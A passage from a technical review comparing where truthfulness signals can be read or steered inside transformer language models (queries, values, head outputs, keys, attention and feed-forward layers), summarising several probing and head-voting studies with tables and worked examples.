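| Queries | 84.4 | 65.8 | 86.8 | 75.7 |
| Values | 79.0 | 83.1 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Queries and values | 84.4 | 80.7 | 87.7 | 86.4 |

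Steering queries, values or both gave the top score in three of the four columns, but some of the leads are tiny. With 243 questions, the difference between 83.1% and 82.3% is two answers. The 16-point gap between values and head outputs in Llama's open-ended test is much too large to be chance.

That 16-point gap seems odd at first, because steering a value and steering a head output are the same operation. A vector added to every value arrives unchanged in the head output, which is where Inference-Time Intervention adds its vector. The two methods differ only in which vector they add and to which heads, except that in Llama four heads share each value and so receive the same shift. Value steering uses the average difference between the last token's values for true and false texts. Head-output steering uses the same difference between head outputs, which also reflects what the head picked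 up from other tokens. The gap is therefore evidence that values supply a better direction or lead to a better choice of heads, but it doesn't show that the value is a better place to intervene.

The best settings also steered most or all of the available components, rather than a few specialised heads. For the open-ended test in Llama, the search selected 176 of the 256 values and, for head outputs, all 1,024 heads at a strength of 1.0. Steering the fused attention output at every layer, at a strength of 1.05, gave the same 67.1% as steering the head outputs. This is expected, because the linear output projection makes the two methods nearly identical once every head is included.

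Query steering did better than value steering on multiple-choice questions but worse on open-ended answers. Torop and colleagues suggest this is because the multiple-choice prompt contains both the correct and the incorrect option. Query steering moves attention between tokens, which is more useful when the right answer is already among them.

Much of the open-ended gain came from the steered models answering more often. The unsteered Llama gave truthful answers 80.7% of the time but informative ones only 65.0% of the time, since "I don't know" counts as truthful but not informative. Value steering raised these figures to 85.2% and 96.7%. Query steering made 92.6% of the answers informative but lowered the truthful share to 71.6%. It still beat the unsteered model on the combined score, but that gain is hard to call an improvement in truthfulness.

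Layer-input steering was a strong competitor in all four columns, and the algebra in the previous section explains why. Shifting the input shifts queries, keys and values together. The key shift cancels (ignoring rotation), so the net effect is to shift the queries and values of every head in the layer at the same strength. Torop and colleagues found that queries tolerate a shift three to eight times larger than values do before the text degrades. Input steering is therefore limited to the strength that values tolerate, which is probably too weak for the queries.

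### Using only the length of a vector

Ho and colleagues went without a trained probe. For each head they computed the head norm, the length of its output vector at the last token:

$$\lVert a_t^h \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{128} \left(a_{t,i}^h\right)^2}$$

This number was usually between 0.5 and 3. A single norm means little by itself, so they compared norms only between different answers to the same question. They ran the model once per answer, on the question followed by that answer, which gave 1,024 norms per answer in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads.

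Some heads tend to produce a longer output vector for the correct answer, and others a shorter one. To tell them apart, Ho and colleagues used 30 questions with known answers and counted, for each head, how often the longest vector belonged to the correct answer and how often the shortest did. If the longest was correct 8 times and the shortest 17 times, they would use the "shortest" rule for that head and record its accuracy as 17 out of 30, or 57%. They kept the heads whose accuracy reached the 85th percentile and called them voters. For the test on TruthfulQA, the 30 questions came from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so the selection used no TruthfulQA data.

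Each voter applies its rule to a new question, and the majority decides the answer. In an invented example, five voters are asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Answer A is that nothing in particular happens, B is that you will develop arthritis, and C is that your fingers will grow longer.

| Voter | Rule | Norm for A | Norm for B | Norm for C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | longest | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 | A |
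| 2 | shortest | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | A |
| 3 | longest | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | B |
| 4 | longest | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | A |
| 5 | shortest | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | C |

A wins with three of the five votes, although two heads are wrong. The real procedure uses many more heads. In the open-weight model Mistral-7B-Instruct, it used 251, about a quarter of the total. This is more than the 85th percentile would suggest, probably because many heads tie when there are only 30 questions.

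On the MC1 version of TruthfulQA, Mistral's average head was right 37.29% of the time, its best head 69.77%, and the vote 78.09%. Choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability scored 53.86%. The vote improved on this method by even more in the other three models tested. Llama 2 7B chat, for example, went from 34.27% to 70.13%. Over 200 random draws of the 30 questions, Mistral's voting score stayed between 77.2% and 80.8%, so the choice of questions mattered little.

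The increase from 69.77% to 78.09% depends on the voters making different mistakes. Ho and colleagues grouped the voters by the questions they got wrong. Accuracy held up fairly well when they removed some voters from every group, but when they emptied the groups one at a time, it dropped sharply each time a group ran out.

TurnTrout's decision tree, which was not given the questions, scored slightly higher than the vote, so head norms could also be responding to wording. However, the tree learned its patterns from TruthfulQA answers, while Ho and colleagues chose the voting heads using science questions, which need not contain the same patterns. Some heads' norms could still depend on general features of an answer, such as its length or how definite it is, and the selection procedure would not detect this.

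On nine other multiple-choice datasets, most of them about common sense, the results for Mistral were mixed. On QASC, a science dataset, accuracy rose from 31.53% using answer probabilities to 66.09%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a scene, it fell from 75.28% to 63.35%. Correct answers in HellaSwag are not true in any ordinary sense, so a method that measured only truth might well fail there.

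### Heads that depend on the full stop

Ho and colleagues distinguish two types of voter by what they attend to. In Mistral on TruthfulQA, 165 voters attend mainly to the final tokens and punctuation, and the researchers think these respond to the structure of a finished statement. The other 86 attend to associations between particular words, such as "can" and "fly". The two types are about equally accurate when used alone, averaging 42.17% and 39.49%.

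Removing the full stop at the end of each answer lowered the TruthfulQA score by 25.34 points, to about 53%. This is no better than the model's own answer probabilities, so the method's whole advantage on this dataset depends on the full stop. The model may gather its information about a completed sentence there, in which case the drop is better evidence of where the signal is than of what it represents. But the method would still do much worse on text without final punctuation, even though punctuation doesn't change whether an answer is true.

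Ho and colleagues link the fall to the punctuation-dependent voters. Accuracy also fell by 34.87 points on QASC, 17.05 on CosmosQA and 16.21 on HellaSwag, and such voters are the majority in all three. The dialogue dataset CICERO v2 does not fit this explanation, because punctuation-dependent voters are the majority there too, yet accuracy did not change. Accuracy also stayed exactly the same on two other datasets. Removing the last token should change every norm to some extent, so a change of exactly zero over a whole dataset is suspicious. Perhaps the answers in these datasets seldom end with a full stop, so there was nothing to remove.

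### The same vote with other vectors

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues repeat the procedure in Mistral with the lengths of other vectors. They compare queries, keys, values, head outputs, the attention output after the output projection, and two feed-forward vectors they label FFN1 and FFN2. The last column shows the average score over all ten datasets, including TruthfulQA.

| Vector | TruthfulQA (%) | Average of ten datasets (%) |
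|---|---|---|
| Head output | 78.09 | 67.4 |
| Query | 71.60 | 53.9 |
| Key | 66.46 | 50.6 |
| Value | 64.38 | 55.8 |
| Attention output | 60.47 | 48.2 |
| FFN2 | 48.10 | 43.3 |
| FFN1 | 47.25 | 43.7 |

Head outputs came first on nine of the ten datasets. On the other, CommonsenseQA 2.0, values led by about one point. Whether queries or values did better depended on the dataset. Queries were clearly ahead on TruthfulQA, but values were ahead on seven of the other nine.

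Ho and colleagues offer several explanations. Length is a crude measure, and they argue that it works better on small vectors than on large ones. The output projection mixes heads that carry a truth signal with heads that do not. The attention output has 4,096 numbers, 32 times as many as a head output, so changes unrelated to truth can easily hide a difference in length. They regard queries and values as intermediate steps in a retrieval process whose final product is the head output.

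The argument about size applies much more to lengths than to linear probes. A probe can give an irrelevant dimension a weight of zero, but a length always includes every dimension. For example, (4, 3) and (3, 4) both have length 5, but a probe with the direction (1, −1) gives them different scores, 1 and −1. The attention output's low score in this table is therefore weak evidence about how well a linear probe would work on it.

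Heads also have the advantage of more votes. Mistral has 1,024 head outputs but only 32 attention outputs, and if the same percentile applied to both, about five attention outputs would remain to vote. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the best single head reached 69.77% accuracy, higher than the attention outputs combined. But that figure may be inflated, because the head was the best of 1,024 on the test questions themselves.

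There are 1,024 queries and 1,024 head outputs, so the number of votes cannot explain why head outputs do better. A likelier reason is that a head output's length depends on attention. For example, if a head attends to two tokens with values (1, 0) and (0, 1), its output has length 1 when all the weight is on one token. When the weight is split equally, the output is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 0.71. Unlike the length of the last token's value, the length of a head output therefore partly reflects how concentrated the head's attention is and which tokens it falls on.

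### Why the two studies can disagree

Values do better than head outputs with linear probes but worse in the vote on lengths, and both results may well be correct. Torop and colleagues counted good locations, while Ho and colleagues combined them. All the queries and values at one token in a layer are linear functions of the same layer input, so their probes may often fail on the same texts. Head outputs in that layer can draw on different earlier tokens, so their errors can vary more. That variety makes a vote more accurate but doesn't affect a count of good locations. This explanation is a guess, since neither study measured how far the errors overlap for each kind of vector.

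The tasks differ too. A mean-difference probe needs one cut-off that works for texts about any subject. The vote only has to rank the answers to a single question, so anything that lengthens the vectors for all of them, such as an unusual topic, cancels out. Ranking is easier in this respect, but it also means the method cannot judge a statement with nothing to compare it to, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

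A study would resolve most of this if it trained linear probes on all four kinds of vector in one model and reported the best location and a combined score along with the share. Until then, the evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that queries and values have more locations with a readable signal, and that head outputs are the best choice for a method that uses length.

### How little is known about keys

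The only direct evidence on keys is in an appendix of each study. Torop and colleagues show that more keys than head outputs reach high accuracy in two models, though they again give curves and no table.

The TruthfulQA score of 66.46% that Ho and colleagues report for keys is hard to interpret. Mistral 7B has eight key heads in every layer, but they say its key is not multi-headed, which may mean that they measured one length for all the keys in a layer together. If so, the score is respectable given that it was based on far fewer votes than the score for queries.

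Two studies from 2026 use keys but don't isolate them from values. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* estimates whether reasoning is correct so far. It inserts a special token that attends to the stored keys and values of the earlier text through a small trained add-on. The keys determine where this token attends and the values determine what it receives, so the method's accuracy can't be attributed to either alone. *Beyond Speedup* examines whether stored keys and values can replace the residual stream for tasks such as self-evaluation, and also treats the two as a unit.

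Another reason to be cautious about keys is that Torop and colleagues' probes read them at the last token. A token's key affects only the attention that this token and later ones pay to it. If the text ends at that token, its key has affected only how much the token attends to itself. A probe could read the key well even though the model would have made almost no use of it yet.

### Attention weights and the True/False heads

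Attention weights depend on products of queries and keys, so they can carry a truth signal that separate probes on the queries and keys would miss. For example, suppose a query and a key can each be 1 or −1, and a statement is true exactly when the two match. If all four combinations are equally common, a probe on either one alone is right half the time, but their product is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

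Ni and colleagues found heads that seem to work this way in Vicuna-33B, a chat model with 60 layers of 52 heads. They gave the model short artificial puzzles, such as one which states that Tom has a car, Lisa has a piano and John has a sweater, then asks whether the person who has the car is Lisa. They traced the model's yes or no answer back through the network to four important heads: two "True heads" in layer 14, and two "False heads", one in layer 14 and one in layer 15.

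These heads compare two words of the claim. The query at one word and the key at the other each carry what the context has linked to that word (Lisa and the piano for the query, Tom and the car for the key). A True head attends strongly from one word to the other when the two match, and a False head does so when they don't.

Ni and colleagues reduced each head to one number per text, the largest attention weight it gives anywhere in the text to a token other than the first. They trained a small neural network on the numbers from four heads to predict whether a statement was true. The network was right 85.63% of the time on four subsets of Geometry of Truth, a collection of simple true and false statements, where guessing gives 50%. It reached 87.07% on SNLI, where the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Vicuna-33B itself, after seeing one example,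 answered 89.69% correctly on Geometry of Truth and 96.80% on SNLI.

This is a lot of information for four numbers. Ni and colleagues also selected the heads using the puzzles, not for their performance on these two datasets. The result on Geometry of Truth is more surprising because its statements come without a context to check them against, so the match must involve information already stored in the model.

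They also set the attention of these heads by hand in three sizes of Vicuna. When the right answer was yes, they forced the True heads to attend correctly and disabled the False heads, and when it was no, they did the reverse. Accuracy on three of the puzzle tasks rose by 17% in the 7B model, 14% in the 13B model and 6% in the 33B model. This shows that the model's answers on these puzzles depend on the heads, but it isn't a way to make a model more accurate, because the experimenters had to know the right answer first.

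It is less certain how special the four heads are on ordinary statements. Ni and colleagues compare their classifier with whole language models. Comparing it with four other heads, chosen at random from the model's 3,120, would be more informative, especially because Guo and colleagues found that randomly chosen heads did almost as well as the best ones once they averaged over all the layers.

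## Do feed-forward layers carry more or less of the signal than attention?

The comparisons so far have mostly been between vectors inside attention, but in Llama 2 7B the feed-forward layer holds about two thirds of each layer's parameters. Two studies from mid-2026 measured both components and got results that seem to conflict. In one, attention outputs separate true from false sentences better than feed-forward outputs do. In the other, the feed-forward layers supply more than five times as much of the signal as attention. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the studies' measures and labels.

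### Attention leads in 14 small models

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, probed 14 open-weight models, each with roughly 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The test used 250 sentence pairs from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts. The sentences in each pair differ only in the words that make one true and the other false, like "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet."

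Every sentence ends with a full stop, where the probe reads the vector, so the last token is the same in both sentences. Without the full stop, the last token would be the answer itself, and the probe could partly be telling two words apart. When Vicidomini left it out, the AUROC at the embeddings, before the first layer, averaged 0.534 across six models.

To find a truth direction, Vicidomini subtracts the false sentence's vector from the true one's in each training pair. This gives a difference $d_i$ for each pair, and the direction is the unit vector along which these differences are largest overall:

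$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \sum_i (d_i \cdot w)^2$$

Because of the squares, it doesn't matter which sentence in a pair is labelled "true". The method needs the labels only afterwards, to decide which end of the direction means true. A mean-difference probe uses the average of the same differences, so the two directions will be close if most differences point the same way.

Vicidomini fitted a separate direction to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream in every layer, and scored each on held-out pairs. The table gives the AUROCs at the layer where the residual stream scores highest. The last column is for a more flexible probe, a logistic classifier on the whole residual stream.

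| Model | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream | Residual stream, logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.785 | 0.742 | 0.700 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.845 | 0.734 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.868 | 0.848 | 0.829 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 0.850 | 0.827 | 0.792 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.895 | 0.815 | 0.776 | 0.875 |
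| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.898 | 0.882 | 0.876 | 0.883 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.821 | 0.772 | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.787 | 0.903 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.849 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.831 |
| Granite 1B | 0.821 | 0.788 | 0.657 | 0.806 |
| Granite 3B | 0.822 | 0.685 | 0.684 | 0.832 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.674 | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.644 |
| Phi-2 | 0.822 | 0.716 | 0.691 | 0.759 |

Vicidomini counts a difference between attention and feed-forward outputs as real only if it exceeds both 0.03 and twice its standard deviation over five random splits of the pairs. By this rule, attention leads at this layer in ten of the 14 models, and the feed-forward output leads in none. Neither leads in Qwen2.5 3B, its Coder and Instruct versions, or Gemma 2 2B Instruct. But the splits all reuse the same 250 pairs, and the sampling error of a single AUROC is about 0.022, so the smallest leads, such as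 0.033 in Granite 1B, could still be due to chance.

Attention clearly carries more of the signal in the early and middle layers, but the feed-forward outputs catch up in the later ones. Vicidomini calls this a stable alternation, although it sounds more like attention's lead shrinking in later layers.

Measuring the signal at the full stop favours attention. The full stop is the same token in the true and false sentences, so any difference between them must reach it through attention, and the feed-forward layer there can only transform that input. But attention may carry information that feed-forward layers computed at earlier tokens such as the answer word. A high score for the attention output therefore doesn't mean that attention computed whether the sentence was true.

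The residual stream scores lower than the attention output in all 14 models, even though it contains that output. But the logistic probe on the residual stream, shown in the last column, comes within about 0.03 of the attention score in every model except Phi-2, and exceeds it in six. So the residual stream probably holds about as much linear information, but its largest differences are less closely tied to truth, which makes the signal harder to find with a method that follows those differences. A logistic probe might also raise the feed-forward scores, which could narrow attention's lead.

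*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful intent in conversations rather than truth. It reports that probes on attention or feed-forward activations consistently beat probes on the residual stream.

### Feed-forward layers add more for invented entities

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B Instruct 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real things. They labeled each question by whether the thing it asks about is real, regardless of the model's answer.

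Galeone and colleagues took their direction from the model's output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's row with the final residual vector. They averaged the rows for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and "There", subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris", and scaled the result to length one. A vector that points further along this direction makes a cautious opening more likely.

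The residual stream is a running sum, so its position along any fixed direction $d$ splits exactly into contributions. With $x^0$ for the embedding of the last prompt token, and $o^\ell$ and $m^\ell$ for what attention and the feed-forward layer add in layer $\ell$:

$$d \cdot x^{\text{final}} = d \cdot x^0 + \sum_\ell d \cdot o^\ell + \sum_\ell d \cdot m^\ell$$

For each component, Galeone and colleagues compared the average contribution for invented entities with the average for real ones. The averages differed by 42.3 for the feed-forward layers and by 7.5 for attention, a ratio of 5.66 by their calculation. The two differences add up to 49.8, which matches the difference they measured in the residual stream at layer 25.

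Late feed-forward layers, from 18 to 25, each added about 5 to 7. Elsewhere, the paper gives a gap of only about 0.01 at any single feed-forward layer, and these figures can't both describe the same quantity. The smaller figure may come from outputs measured before Gemma 2 rescales them and adds them to the residual stream. Vicidomini found that readings taken before this rescaling don't add up to the change in the stream.

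This direction may not measure knowledge at all. In Gemma 2 2B before instruction tuning, the gap along it was −23.2, so the model leaned more towards a cautious opening for real entities than for invented ones. The direction seems to track how the model is about to begin its reply, which makes the large contribution from late layers less surprising.

### Classifying well and adding much

A contribution of the kind Galeone and colleagues measured depends only on the distance between the average for true texts and the average for false ones, however widely individual texts scatter around them. An AUROC also depends on that scatter, because it reflects how much the scores of true and false texts overlap. In the invented example below, each component adds a number along a fixed direction for each of three true texts and three false ones.

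| Component | True texts | False texts | Gap between averages | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Feed-forward | 10, 4, 1 | 5, 0, −2 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Sum of both | 11.1, 5.0, 1.9 | 5.1, 0.0, −2.1 | 5 | 0.78 |

The feed-forward layer contributes four times as much as attention, but it puts two of the nine true-false pairs in the wrong order, while attention classifies perfectly. Adding the two outputs together works no better than using the feed-forward layer alone, because attention's small, reliable difference is lost in the feed-forward layer's much larger scatter. Truth can therefore be harder to read from a residual stream than from one of the outputs added to it.

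Vicidomini reports both the gap and the gap divided by the spread within the classes, a standard effect size called $d'$. In the example, $d'$ is 10 for attention and about 1 for the feed-forward layer. The two measures can also disagree in real models. The gap for the feed-forward output is 0.575 in Qwen2.5 3B and 0.043 in Granite 1B, about 13 times smaller, but the effect sizes are nearly the same, at 0.68 and 0.69.

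A probe's direction is also fitted to its own input. Suppose the attention output is (0, 1) for every true text and (0, −1) for every false one. A probe on that output classifies every text correctly, but attention contributes nothing along the direction (1, 0).

Gemma 2 2B Instruct appears in both studies, and the results for it are compatible. On Vicidomini's sentences, its attention and feed-forward outputs classify almost equally well, at 0.898 and 0.882. Galeone and colleagues also found that the output of a single attention head in layer 9 told invented entities from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Within their own study, then, attention contributes little along the chosen direction but contains everything a classifier needs. (With only 100 questions, many of them about entities with obviously made-up names, a perfect score is easier to reach than it would be on ordinary statements.)

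The sign of a contribution also matters. If a component's output is consistently lower for true texts, a probe on that component can classify them just as accurately, but in the residual stream the output cancels part of what other components have added. Vicidomini found that feed-forward layers often oppose the existing truth direction in this way. In Llama 3.2 3B, the effect sizes were +1.63 for attention and −1.43 for the feed-forward layer at the peak, measured along a direction fitted to the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer adds its output.

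When Vicidomini fitted the direction just after that addition, the same feed-forward layer scored +0.49 and the next one −1.25. The positive score is partly circular, because the layer's own output helped determine the direction. Attention has a similar advantage in the earlier comparison, since its output is already in the stream by then. To avoid this, Vicidomini also measured later layers, which had no influence on the direction. Attention was still positive and the feed-forward layers negative almost everywhere. One exception is Granite 3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks, where the feed-forward contribution at the peak was +0.47.

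On true and false sentences, attention usually scores higher than feed-forward layers on both measures, so the choice of measure can't fully explain why Galeone and colleagues found the opposite. They also used a different label and a direction tied to the model's next word, and they added up contributions over all layers instead of looking at one. Repeating their sum on CounterFact sentences, with a direction fitted to true and false text, would help show which of these differences matters most.

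### Removing one component at a time

Both studies also removed components by setting their outputs to zero while the model ran. Vicidomini did this in nine models for the three layers after the peak, then fitted a new truth direction at the end of those layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the AUROC normally fell from 0.785 before the three layers to 0.740 after them. Removing the feed-forward outputs raised the final AUROC to 0.847, while removing the attention outputs lowered it to 0.593.

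The other models behaved similarly. Removing the feed-forward outputs raised the final AUROC in all nine, by 0.05 to 0.21 in the results table, although the text gives the minimum as 0.019. Removing attention lowered the AUROC in eight, though barely in Qwen2.5 1.5B, and made no clear difference in Granite 3B.

A finer test suggests that feed-forward layers erase some of the truth signal, but that this explains only a small part of its decline. In six models, Vicidomini removed only the part of the feed-forward output that lies along the truth direction. This recovered 0.014 on average, while removing a random direction recovered nothing. Removing everything except that part made later readings worse by 0.02 to 0.03 in three of the models, so later layers seem to turn some of the rest of the output back into a readable signal. The remaining decline may come from feed-forward outputs adding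 variation that has little to do with truth, as in the invented example.

Vicidomini also separately replaced the feed-forward layer's gate and "up" branches with their averages over the two sentences of a pair, which removes any difference between true and false from the replaced branch. In six of the seven models where this was possible, averaging the "up" branch recovered more signal than averaging the gate. In Qwen2.5 3B, the gains were 0.064 for the "up" branch and 0.008 for the gate. The exception was TinyLlama, where averaging the gate recovered slightly more.

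Galeone and colleagues measured the model's behaviour instead of a probe's score. Gemma normally declined to answer 60% of the questions about invented entities in this test. Without attention outputs in layers 17 to 25, it declined 75%, but its accuracy on real entities fell from 100% to 95%. Removing attention from layer 13 onwards left it unable to answer anything. They conclude that late attention is dispensable, but the rise from 60% to 75% is probably only three questions, since the 60% baseline matches the one for a 20-question set they use elsewhere.

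They did not run the matching test on feed-forward layers. In the closest test, they disabled the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished the two kinds of entity, and this changed nothing. Their evidence that feed-forward layers carry the signal therefore comes only from the projections.

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each question from a model and trained a probe on the last layer's activations to predict the share that were correct. They then set the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time to zero and measured how much the model's accuracy and the probe's confidence changed. They did this for eight Llama and Gemma models on five question sets, most of which test factual recall.

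Across these removals, changes in the probe's confidence predicted changes in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. Teplica and colleagues estimated chance by shuffling the attention layers and the feed-forward layers separately, so the result can't come from one type simply mattering more than the other. They take it as evidence that a model's uncertainty arises in the same parts of the network as its answers. The experiment does not rank the two components, but it suggests that looking for a separate "truth component" of either type may be a mistake, at least for this label.

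General damage to the model could explain part of the result. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing an early or late feed-forward layer can leave a model unable to write coherent text, which would lower its accuracy and could disturb any probe. Their results for Llama 2 13B on one set of school science questions fit this explanation. The probe's balanced accuracy was 50.1%, no better than guessing, yet its confidence tracked the effect of the removals very closely ($R^2 = 0.84$).

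### Votes from single feed-forward activations

All these studies treat the feed-forward output as one vector. TruthV, a method from Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, splits that output into a weighted sum of the columns of the layer's last matrix, called the feed-forward value vectors. The columns are fixed, so the method uses each column's weight, a single number that changes with the text.

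Liu, Huang and colleagues run the model on a question once with each possible answer, as Ho and colleagues do in their vote on head norms. Using 30 questions with known answers, they count how often the correct answer gives each column its largest weight at the last token. They keep the best 0.1% of columns, about 352 of the 352,256 (32 × 11,008) in Llama 2 7B, and take a vote among them on new questions. A second version uses the smallest weight instead and usually does about as well.

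The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of TruthV (using the largest weight) and head norms on TruthfulQA and on average across the ten datasets that Ho and colleagues used.

| Model | TruthfulQA: head norms | TruthfulQA: TruthV | Ten datasets: head norms | Ten datasets: TruthV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 70.01 | 70.13 | 57.82 | 65.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 63.16 | 69.40 | 61.67 | 70.33 |
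| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 58.02 | 60.71 | 52.27 | 58.03 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.67 | 67.32 | 63.26 | 70.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 58.63 | 68.05 | 60.38 | 70.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 78.09 | 79.68 | 71.93 | 78.36 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 76.62 | 70.38 | 62.78 | 70.23 |

On the ten-dataset average, TruthV leads by about 6 to 10 points in every model. On TruthfulQA, TruthV is well ahead in two models, head norms are well ahead in Llama 2 13B and slightly ahead in Qwen3 4B, and the two methods are fairly close in the rest. Much of TruthV's average lead comes from datasets such as HellaSwag, which don't test truth in the ordinary sense.

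Thirty questions are very few for choosing among 352,256 columns. If every column guessed at random among four options, the best 0.1% would still get about 16 of the 30 right, so some of the selected columns were probably chosen by luck. More data sometimes helps a lot. When Liu, Huang and colleagues selected columns on the full training set, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the science dataset QASC rose from 50.11% to 71.60%, although they also tuned the number of columns in that test.

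Some columns clearly respond to correct answers. On training sets with at least 1,000 questions, most performed close to chance, but a few did far better than luck could explain. Averages over a whole feed-forward layer can easily miss such a sparse signal, which may be why feed-forward vectors did worst when Ho and colleagues compared vector lengths. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the overall sharpness of feed-forward activations hardly differed between factual and hallucinated text, whereas attention was more spread out for hallucinations on both datasets.

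Like head norms, TruthV can only rank answers to the same question. Liu, Huang and colleagues plotted the weights of the best column on PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical reasoning, and the weights for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily. The weights fall in a different range for each question, and the correct answer's weight tends to be higher only within that range, so no single cut-off works for all questions.

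TruthV's lead over head norms is also weak evidence that feed-forward layers contain more of the signal than heads do. In Llama 2 7B, TruthV selects from 352,256 numbers, while the method of Ho and colleagues has 1,024 norms, each summarizing 128 numbers. A fairer comparison would apply TruthV's selection method to the 131,072 individual numbers in the head outputs.

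## Why might separate heads read better than one mixed vector?

Some studies so far have found truth easier to read from single heads than from mixed vectors, even though the mixed vectors include every head's contribution. The attention output is the sum of these contributions, and the model then adds it to the residual stream. The heads' advantage may come partly from the network, partly from the limits of probes, and partly from how researchers pick the best head.

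### What linear algebra allows

A linear probe on a query computes a score $w \cdot q$. Since the query is a matrix times the layer input, the probe's direction can be moved to the other side of that matrix:

$$w \cdot q_t^h = w \cdot (W_Q^h z_t) = \left((W_Q^h)^\top w\right) \cdot z_t$$

Every linear probe on a query therefore has an exact twin on the normalised layer input, which gives every text the same score. The same holds for keys and values. With unlimited training data, the best probe on the input would be at least as accurate as the best probe on any query. The large share of good queries and values that Torop and colleagues found can show that the signal is easy to learn there, but not that the input lacks it. (If a researcher reads queries after the position-dependent rotation, the twin changes with the length of the text, and the argument no longer holds exactly.)

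Similar reasoning applies to the output projection, which in Llama 2 7B turns 4,096 numbers from the heads into 4,096 numbers of attention output. If the projection matrix is invertible, multiplying the attention output by the inverse recovers all the head outputs, so for any probe on one head, there is a probe on the attention output that gives the same predictions.

In trained models, however, the projection shrinks some directions much more than others. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the effective rank, which is the number of directions in use, adjusted for how evenly the variation is spread among them. Two directions have an effective rank of 2 if they vary equally, and about 1.4 if one varies nine times as much as the other. In Llama 3.1 8B and other models, the effective rank was about 60% of the available dimensions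 for the attention output, compared with about 90% for the feed-forward output and the residual stream. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the attention output's low effective rank to the output projection.

A probe can compensate for a shrunken direction by giving it a large weight, but common training methods penalise large weights, and a mean-difference probe cannot rescale directions at all. Rounding may also lose information. In about a quarter of the directions, the attention output varies less than 1% as much as in the strongest one, and 1% is roughly the resolution of bfloat16, a number format many models use. A truth signal in such a direction would be easier to read before the projection, though nobody has shown that truth signals lie there.

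Adding the attention output to the residual stream can erase a signal, because it combines two vectors of 4,096 numbers into one. Suppose that along some direction the attention output is 1 for true texts and 0 for false ones, while the stream is already −1 for true texts and 0 for false ones. The sum is 0 for every text, so a probe can no longer read the signal along that direction.

Mixing the heads' outputs into one vector does not necessarily destroy information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that transformer language models map different input texts to different internal representations. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from hidden activations. A sufficiently powerful decoder could therefore recover the text and check its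 facts elsewhere. Researchers who compare representations are measuring how easily a simple classifier can read a signal, not whether the information is present.

A head output can also contain information that its layer's input lacked. In the first layer, for the sentence "The capital of France is Rome", the input at "Rome" contains no information about France, so no probe on it could detect whether the claim is true. Attention first has to bring that information to "Rome". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a toy transformer with one layer and one head, where the attribute's token becomes informative only after it has attended to the subject. This gives a head an advantage over the residual stream before attention, but not necessarily over the stream after it.

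### Dilution by the other heads

Suppose one head's output, measured along some direction, averages 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The averages are two standard deviations apart, and a cut-off at zero classifies 84% of texts correctly. Now 31 other heads add independent noise along the same direction, each with a standard deviation of 1 and no truth signal. The averages stay where they were, but the variances add up to 32, so the standard deviation grows to about 5.7. With $\Phi(x)$ for the share of a normal distribution below $x$ standard deviations, accuracy falls from

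$$\Phi(1) = 84\% \quad\text{to}\quad \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{32}}\right) = 57\%$$

A probe on the whole vector can undo this if the noise also shows up in other dimensions. For example, suppose the first number in a vector is the signal plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. A probe with the direction (1, 0) reads the signal with the noise still in it, while one with the direction (1, −1) subtracts the noise and recovers the signal exactly. If the output projection is invertible, such a correction always exists for the attention output. It may not exist for the residual stream, which has more sources of noise than dimensions.

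A mean-difference probe would miss the correction. The second number has the same average for true and false texts, so the probe gives it no weight. Logistic regression can find the correction, but it has to learn from examples how noise is correlated across thousands of dimensions.

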